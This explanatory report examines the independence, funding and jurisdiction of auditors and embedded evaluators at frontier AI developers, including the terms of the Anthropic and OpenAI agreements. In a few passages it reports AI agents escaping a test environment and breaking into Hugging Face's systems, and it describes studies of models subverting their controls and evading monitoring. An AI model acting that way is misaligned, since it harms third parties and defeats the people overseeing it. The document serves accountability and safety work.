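# Independence and Jurisdiction of Third-Party Auditors of Frontier AI Developers

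## What makes an auditor independent, and where does jurisdiction come in?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A third-party auditor is an organisation that checks a developer's safety claims and practices using non-public information, and that the developer neither owns nor governs. At the end of September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the document includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". There are no uniform rules yet on who can fill this role, what information they can see or who pays them.

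Developers mostly choose their own auditors, and an auditor that depends on the goodwill of the company it checks has reasons to be lenient. Using an auditor in another country might help, because it might be harder to win over or threaten, though it might also see less. A developer's home jurisdiction is the country whose courts and government have primary authority over it. Legal reach is the power of a government or court to compel, restrict or punish a person or organisation, at home or abroad. An auditor in another country may therefore still be within the home jurisdiction's legal reach.

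### What an audit examines, and who else does the checking

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an audit would involve. Several of its more than forty authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and so have an interest in the auditing business growing. The paper divides an audit into two activities. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation measures the developer's systems and practices against a standard, which may be a law, industry practice or the company's own policy. The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse (such as a cyberattack), unintended system behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that grow out of people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They exclude slower changes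 to society, such as the gradual loss of skills.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess the whole company rather than a single model. An auditor could be right about a flagship chatbot and still be wrong about its developer, because the developer also runs internal research models, previews for partners and versions with different safeguards for particular customers. The paper calls this an abstraction error. To avoid it, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware matters because a gap in the records of who used which chips may point to an undisclosed training run. Governance covers who makes decisions and what incentives they face, which helps an auditor judge how far to trust the developer's other documents.

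An evaluator has a narrower job than an auditor. It tests models or safeguards, and its results may form one part of an audit. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes three roles for an outside assessor. It may confirm the developer's tests by re-running them or checking the reasoning, apply its own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, in which case it is closer to extra staff than to a check on the developer. The report expressly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance. It also recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", whereas Brundage and colleagues ask for deep access to internal records. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months with some of the access an employee has, make the distinction between evaluators and auditors less clear. Everyday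 usage does too. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them.

A regulator differs from both because it can use the power of the state to set binding rules, demand documents and impose penalties. An auditor has only the rights that its contract or an audit law grants, and it produces a report. Government bodies can also act as evaluators, as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did when they tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and partly to stop power over AI from gathering in one institution. Their plan needs an audit overseer, a body that licenses, inspects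 and disciplines auditors. They would model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which does this for the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

### Capture, pressure and withholding

A competent auditor can still fail because of its relations with the developer or the developer's government. Capture is an auditor's lasting bias towards the interests of the party it audits, and it can come through money, careers, familiarity or dependence on access. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several routes: reliance on contracts from one company, shares in that company, bonuses tied to its results, and the prospect of a job there later. An auditor can have an incentive to favour a developer even without being paid. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free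 use of their products. But NPR reports that METR disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The disclosure is evidence of an incentive, not of a biased finding.

Pressure is a specific threat or inducement meant to change what an auditor examines or reports. The nearest AI example is disputed, and the threat would be to an auditor's sources rather than to the auditor. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni added that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his characterisation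 and says it remains committed to outside assessors. If the two men are right, the dismissals would narrow what an evaluator can examine by discouraging employees from talking to it.

Information withholding means that the developer or its government keeps relevant evidence from the auditor. A short timetable can do this even if nobody hides a document. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release but got four. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

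Brundage and colleagues would adopt most of the standard defences against capture used in financial auditing and similar fields. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the audited company, people would have to wait before moving between auditor and developer, and fees would not depend on the result. Limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client are harder to apply to AI. In other fields, a client that supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees typically counts as a threat to its independence. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and at least eleven to keep each below 10. Few companies work at the frontier, so an auditor that specialises in them can hardly comply. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with plenty of other business.

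Hiring a foreign auditor doesn't remove this dependence. A Californian developer can decline to renew a contract with a Finnish firm as easily as with a local one, and it can deny either firm access to its next model. Professional ties also cross borders. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met those they assess through work. Distance might weaken social ties, however. METR disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some of the people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Distance might also weaken pressure that comes through the home government or its courts, but that depends on what "foreign" means.

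### Five meanings of "foreign auditor"

People who propose a foreign auditor may have any of five things in mind, and each has its own consequences.

1. The country of incorporation. It largely decides which courts can most readily order the organisation to hand over its papers, and which government can most easily close it down.
2. The nationality and residence of the staff. Export controls may restrict whether foreign nationals can see certain information, as Brundage and colleagues note, and a rule of that kind attaches to the person, whatever the employer's address. Residence matters more for pressure: a government can question or prosecute someone who lives on its territory even if the employer sits elsewhere.
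3. The place of work. An auditor who reads files in a guarded room at the developer's office is within the home jurisdiction for as long as the visit lasts. An auditor who works remotely avoids that, but then the data must cross a border. Chinese law requires companies to store personal information and "important data" in the country and to obtain official approval before sending it abroad. The United States has restrictions of its own on giving certain countries access to AI-related data and technology.
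4. The law that governs the contract. It determines how a court will read the confidentiality clause if the developer claims that the auditor disclosed too much. The contract may also name the court.
5. The body that licenses the auditor. Whoever grants a licence can usually withdraw it. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio reports. If a place on such a registry became a condition of doing the work, a firm from Helsinki would depend on California for its livelihood.

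An auditor can be incorporated in one country while almost everything else about it, including its staff's citizenship and place of work, is tied to another. For example, a firm incorporated in Zurich might have American engineers who live in San Francisco and work at the developer's office under a contract governed by California law. Although the firm is foreign, a US court or agency could reach nearly everyone and everything that matters to the audit. A US nonprofit, meanwhile, might have Canadian researchers who test models from Toronto. Most people would call it a domestic auditor, yet export controls might bar its staff from some of the evidence.

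An organisation abroad could combine some advantages of foreign and domestic auditors by employing citizens of the developer's home country who can lawfully see everything. This would solve part of the access problem and protect the organisation's bank account and licence, but the staff with access would be the people the home government can most easily put pressure on.

### The chain from evidence to disclosure

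Accounting researchers have long treated the quality of an audit as a probability. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite as one of the two most used definitions that of DeAngelo, from 1981: the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. For AI it helps to split discovery in two, because an auditor may fail to discover a problem either for want of evidence or for want of skill. That gives

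P(disclosure) = P(access) × P(recognition) × P(reporting)

Access here is the chance that the auditor obtains the evidence of a serious problem. Recognition is the chance that it sees the problem in that evidence, and reporting is the chance that it discloses a problem it has seen. Withholding evidence lowers access. Capture and pressure mostly lower reporting, though a captured auditor may also stop looking for problems.

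A foreign auditor can be more willing than a domestic one to report problems and still disclose fewer of them, because it has less access to evidence. In an example with invented numbers, a domestic auditor has a 0.8 chance of obtaining the evidence of a serious problem, a 0.7 chance of recognising the problem and only a 0.5 chance of reporting it, because it wants the developer to invite it back. It would therefore disclose 28% of serious problems (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5). A foreign auditor is just as skilled and has a 0.8 chance of reporting, but the developer's lawyers and export rules cut its chance of obtaining the evidence to 0.4. It would disclose 22.4% (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8).

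Since recognition is equal, the comparison depends on access and reporting. The domestic auditor obtains the evidence twice as often, while the foreign auditor reports the problems it recognises only 1.6 times as often. With the other numbers held fixed, the foreign auditor would do better if its access rose above 0.5 or its recognition above 0.875, or if the domestic auditor's access fell below 0.64 or its reporting below 0.4. Better reporting alone would not be enough, because a foreign auditor that reported every problem it recognised would reach 0.4 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.28, which only equals the domestic auditor's result.

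Under an auditee-pays arrangement, the audited company selects and pays its auditor. Suppose that someone else did both, and that this alone raised the domestic auditor's reporting from 0.5 to 0.8 without reducing its access. By the same calculation, it would then disclose 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448 of the problems, twice the foreign auditor's share. Only evidence can show whether changing who selects and pays the auditor has an effect that large. An unannounced audit, whose timing and sometimes scope the company does not know beforehand, can improve access because the company has no time to prepare. A back-check can improve reporting because it uses a second, independent measurement to test whether the auditor reported truthfully.

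The formula doesn't account for how the three probabilities affect one another. A developer that expects an auditor to publish bad news has a reason to show it less, so greater candour may reduce access. The formula also leaves out false alarms and the problems that never arise because a developer expects an audit. Finally, it treats missing evidence as a total loss, although a determined auditor can avoid that loss. Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already provide, which turns the refusal into a finding. This only works when the auditor knows that something is missing.

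### Four levels of assurance

The deeper an audit goes, the more the auditor can know about what is missing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how confident an outsider may be in an audit's conclusions. AAL-1 typically takes a few weeks and relies on tests through the model's external interface and a limited set of documents. AAL-2 takes months and includes staff interviews, internal records and re-runs of some of the company's own tests. AAL-3 lasts several years and gives auditors full access to the models and authority to examine any area of concern. AAL-4 adds continuous checks on the hardware and aims for the confidence that states demand when they verify arms control treaties.

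| Level | Can detect | Cannot detect | Who audits, and how independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | One organisation or a small team, with standard conflict-of-interest disclosures |
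| AAL-2, moderate | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations, with waiting periods for staff, several sources of revenue and disclosed terms |
| AAL-3, high | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs, given adequate records of computing power | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring or collusion; tampered hardware supply chains | Several accredited auditors; payment from a source other than the developer; an oversight body that reads unredacted reports |
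| AAL-4, very high | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several independently selected teams; regular unannounced inspections; probably government involvement; possibly representation from several jurisdictions, and security clearances |

In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now, but said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. It estimated, with what it called great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

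At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so even a perfectly candid foreign auditor would be reporting only on what the developer had decided to show it. Resistance to pressure matters more as the audit goes deeper, because an auditor that has seen internal records has more to suppress. The requirements for independence rise accordingly. A payer other than the developer is compulsory from AAL-3, while auditors from several jurisdictions appear only at AAL-4, as something that level "may require". This ranking reflects the judgement of Brundage and colleagues, who admit that evidence on alternative ways of paying auditors is limited and recommend none of them yet.

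The paper's argument for several teams at AAL-4 has a simple basis in probability. Suppose the two hypothetical auditors from before both examine the same developer. If their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one discloses a given problem would be 1 − (0.72 × 0.776), or about 0.44, compared with 0.28 and 0.224 for each alone. But if the developer withholds the same file from both, their failures are linked and much of the gain disappears. That is why the paper calls for teams with "no shared dependencies". Two auditors from different countries do not meet that condition if both rely on the same developer for access.

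One reason the paper gives for using auditors from several countries is a possible agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards. Neither government would trust the other's inspectors with deep access, so neutral auditors would act as intermediaries. Foreign participation would then address distrust between states more than distrust of a company, which is not quite the reason a critic of domestic capture would give for it. AAL-4 may also require security clearances, which governments grant mainly to their own citizens. An audit team that met both conditions would need some members whom the home government had vetted and others whom it had not, and the paper does not specify which of them would see the most sensitive evidence.

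## Who audits frontier AI developers now, and on whose terms?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors who can examine a whole company. The outsiders now working inside frontier developers are evaluators whom the developers chose, and each answers only a few questions about particular models or safeguards. As of December 2026, private contracts set the evaluators' terms, and the two sides have partly described those terms in public.

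### How evaluators got inside

Outside groups have tested AI models for several years. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that evaluators have mostly worked through a model's external interface before its release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that may be too late. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. It argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before releasing it, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator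 when it published this, so it had something to gain, but its main example is serious. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught it.

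In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to bring evaluators inside his company. Reuters reports that he said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

The White House accord followed at the end of the month, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but, according to Reuters, does not specify how the reviews should work. It probably allows evaluators to be British or Californian and to have access for six weeks or a year. OpenAI has since presented its own agreements with evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter post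 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible. He adds that OpenAI mentioned the accord but left out Altman's promise, which had committed the company to much more.

Google and Meta have let an outside organization, METR, examine their internal models at least once, in a pilot exercise that also included Anthropic and OpenAI and is described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). xAI has also given METR access and free use of its models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both publicly supported embedding evaluators. However, such statements commit a company to very little, and the METR exercise covered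 only one month. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further, and enough is public about their agreements to compare the terms.

### Anthropic's choice of Faculty and METR

Anthropic named Faculty, a company incorporated outside the United States, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is a London company owned by Accenture, a consulting group incorporated in Ireland.

The choice also involved a commercial tie. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude models to Accenture's corporate clients. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the company's own test of independence, under which an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty may well pass, because Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic's business comfortably. It would be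 less likely to pass a stricter test that ruled out any significant commercial business with the developer. Being in London doesn't remove that commercial tie, and an American evaluator that sold nothing to Anthropic would have less to lose by criticising it.

Anthropic announced a second arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. METR may publish assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe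 each removal and say whether it thinks the removal is justified.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, may publish without Anthropic's approval. In the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors.

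The arrangement got its first published test three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader scope than the categories the press had described in October.

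METR was allowed to disclose all this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to combine it. Although METR probably had better access than any other evaluator, outside readers have to accept its interpretation without seeing most of the evidence behind it.

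### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered them access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

METR is to look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models, was only a preliminary agreement in November. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had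 said that assessors doing such work would ideally have access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee who studies similar questions.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce controls its own text, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside the company. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

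That restriction on internal models conflicts with the reason for embedding auditors. If the most serious risks may appear during internal use, as Apollo and GovAI argue, the public part of Transluce's report will cover the models for which embedding matters least.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, and it does resemble the supplementary expertise that the Frontier Model Forum describes more than a check on OpenAI. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Even after refusing such an offer, an evaluator knows that its owners could gain a lot from the company's good opinion.

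| Evaluator (developer) | Seat and place of work | Who pays | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Anthropic) | London; Irish-incorporated parent | Unclear | Details still open in October | Unclear; Anthropic reserves approval over reports by new evaluator firms |
| METR (Anthropic) | US nonprofit in Berkeley, California; has space in Anthropic's offices | No fee; free use of models | Close to that of internal risk teams | Its own reports without prior approval, after redactions that it may describe |
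| SecureBio (Anthropic) | US nonprofit | Unclear | Narrow reviews | Only what Anthropic permits |
| Apollo (OpenAI) | Offices in London, San Francisco and Washington; works inside OpenAI | Unclear; Infobae calls it an organisation that OpenAI hired | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, after redactions that it may explain |
| METR (OpenAI) | As above | No fee | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Findings, after redactions |
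| Transluce (OpenAI) | US nonprofit; works on site at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | Findings on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire (OpenAI) | San Francisco; embeds researchers at OpenAI | Unclear | Internals of models in training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

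Apart from Faculty, Apollo has the strongest foreign ties. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that the group has opened a San Francisco office with three people and plans to have ten or more there by the end of the year, while continuing to hire in London. The office locations don't establish where Apollo is incorporated, but that may matter little for the pilot. Apollo's team works inside OpenAI on OpenAI's equipment, so even an all-London team would do the sensitive part of its work within the developer's home jurisdiction.

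The payment column also shows that "auditee-pays" is only partly accurate. METR and Transluce take no fee, but the developer still selected them and decides what they see.

### What Apollo agreed to

Apollo's pilot is the best documented of OpenAI's four and the most disputed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months. They are to investigate subversion, by which Apollo means a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. OpenAI has put the matter as four claims for Apollo to assess:

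1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo receives relevant code and training data, along with the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the models' reasoning and rewards where available. It can also question intermediate versions of models. An external interface would give it far less. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess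 AI safety*. An outsider would find that promise hard to enforce, since a damaging document about training methods is also intellectual property, which OpenAI may withhold.

OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo may discuss confidential matters, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others. That partly addresses the restriction, but an unlisted employee who wanted to report a problem would still have to expect OpenAI to learn of the contact before Apollo could hear the details.

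Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each is to set out methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

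Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week during training, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo finds the gap in records covered by the agreed access. Otherwise, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn that the monitor had been off.

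It is reasonable to require a second source before publishing an accusation, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it is odd that the audited company can be that second source. When the only other evidence lies outside the agreed scope, the company can in effect keep a true finding out of the report, though it must let Apollo announce that it refused.

By early December the two sides disagreed about the scope of the assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had treated it as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said that evaluators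 had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He added that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since both men describe access that centres on reinforcement learning. Chen stresses that this run is very large and that the access is only a beginning. The run's size doesn't settle Meinke's complaint, because one training run may be good evidence about whether training rewarded subversion but is poor evidence about what other models did during months of internal use. Nightingale, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could reach no conclusion. But OpenAI had planned the assessment in two stages,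 so the evidence for the later claims could still arrive.

Apollo complained in public during a negotiation, which an evaluator under effective pressure would not have done. Its agreement gives it the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and that right seems to have been useful in this case.

### Why developers want control over reports

Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to rivals. This worry has some basis, since METR now works with both companies, and both may soon ask investors to value them at a trillion dollars or more. There is also a safety argument for secrecy, because a report explaining how Anthropic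 speeds up its research might help less careful developers do the same.

The facts that developers want to keep secret are often also the evidence of risk. METR's November assessment is the clearest case, because nobody can show in detail how much AI accelerates a company's research without revealing something about how the company does research. Arguments over redaction will therefore continue even if everyone acts in good faith.

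Some of the protections under discussion would create new problems. One would have company employees observe the embedded teams, which would let the company learn what evaluators were looking for during the evaluation. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If that applied to whole organisations, a small group like METR would have to choose a single developer and would depend on it even more.

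According to the same two people, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, weeks after their leaders had promised the opposite. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want approval over full reports, and that it normally redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The two people's accounts are anonymous and deserve some caution, but Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's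 consent.

Two evaluators have themselves provided better evidence that dependence affects what evaluators write. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned for two days but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access it eventually gave. But they also said that when making judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, they had taken into account the risk that a harsh experience might deter developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident.

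This motive is respectable and had nothing to do with fees. It also fits the definition of capture through dependence on access, because nobody has to threaten an evaluator that already worries that it and future evaluators will be shut out.

The investigation had another weakness that more candour would not have fixed. The researchers had six days of access to so many transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident.

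### The dismissed employees

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in the autumn is relevant to the same dependence. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, say they were dismissed because of their dealings with outside evaluators, while OpenAI attributes the dismissals to breaches of its information policies.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that embedded auditing only achieves its aims if auditors get employee-level access and are not simply hired for a specific task. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from.

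The two accounts are compatible. An employee could break a confidentiality rule by giving evaluators help that he thought their work required. Without knowing what the three disclosed, and to whom, one can't say whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished candour. Either way, other employees who don't know exactly what they may share will be careful to share less, and Apollo's agreement now requires evaluators to go through OpenAI to reach anyone who is not on the approved list.

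### How the terms compare with outside standards

Evaluators and researchers proposed minimum conditions before most of these agreements existed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, sets out five conditions and has drawn more than 200 signatures. The signatories include the head of Transluce and members of METR and SecureBio, so the letter partly reflects what evaluators want for themselves.

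For an evaluator to be independent, the developer should not own or govern it, should have no other significant business with it, and should make no payment that depends on its findings. METR and Transluce come close to meeting this standard because neither takes a fee. Faculty clearly has difficulty meeting it because of its parent company.

The letter asks for several evaluators with different expertise, and both developers have engaged more than one. Apollo and METR may both examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which case each report would be a rough check on the other. The letter also asks that evaluators be free to say where they disagree.

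*Transparency.* The letter would allow redactions that protect intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, but only for critical interests and for a limited time. The stated reason for each redaction described above is of this kind. A ban on publishing anything about internal-only models, like the one in Transluce's agreement, goes well beyond what the letter would allow.

*Protection from retaliation.* The signatories ask for safeguards against lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Evaluators that take no fee from the developer have less reason to worry about funding, but they can still lose access. It's hard to see how a contract for a four-month pilot could protect them from being refused another one. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their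 privileged access has drawbacks.

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to that of a highly privileged employee. Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of OpenAI's four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem really able to talk to employees. OpenAI responds that it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects its relationships with the evaluators to deepen.

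GovAI's paper sets out seven design questions, which concern scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. The new arrangements are a clear improvement on timing, since evaluators now see models during training and internal use, but are more mixed on scope. GovAI recommends that developers cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that apply to those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's four pilots concentrate on alignment, with some work on monitoring, and none focuses mainly on agents' permissions.

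OpenAI's agreements differ most from GovAI's proposal on duration. GovAI wants continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, while OpenAI has agreed to six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. Apollo's two reports would roughly match that pace during the pilot, but continuing afterward would require a new agreement. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. A developer that knows when an evaluator will leave can also postpone anything it doesn't want the evaluator to see, which would be harder under continuous assessment.

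Information gathering and terms of engagement again raise the problems of approved staff lists and redaction rights. Escalation, the last of the seven, covers where an evaluator can turn when it finds something urgent or gets no cooperation. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which it may also approach directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

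## What do laws say about who may audit, and from which country?

The agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic leave nearly every decision about an evaluator to the developer. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have begun to replace some of that discretion with legal duties. How useful those duties are depends on who appoints and pays the auditor, which conflicts of interest disqualify it, what access the law guarantees, and whether the law requires, allows or forbids a foreign auditor. The clearest rule on nationality is a European quota, which applies to an advisory panel rather than to audit firms.

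### Illinois and New York

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Large developers will have to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028.

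According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. The law applies even if only part of a developer's activity takes place in Illinois, so it would probably cover a company that has all its staff in San Francisco but offers a model to people in Chicago.

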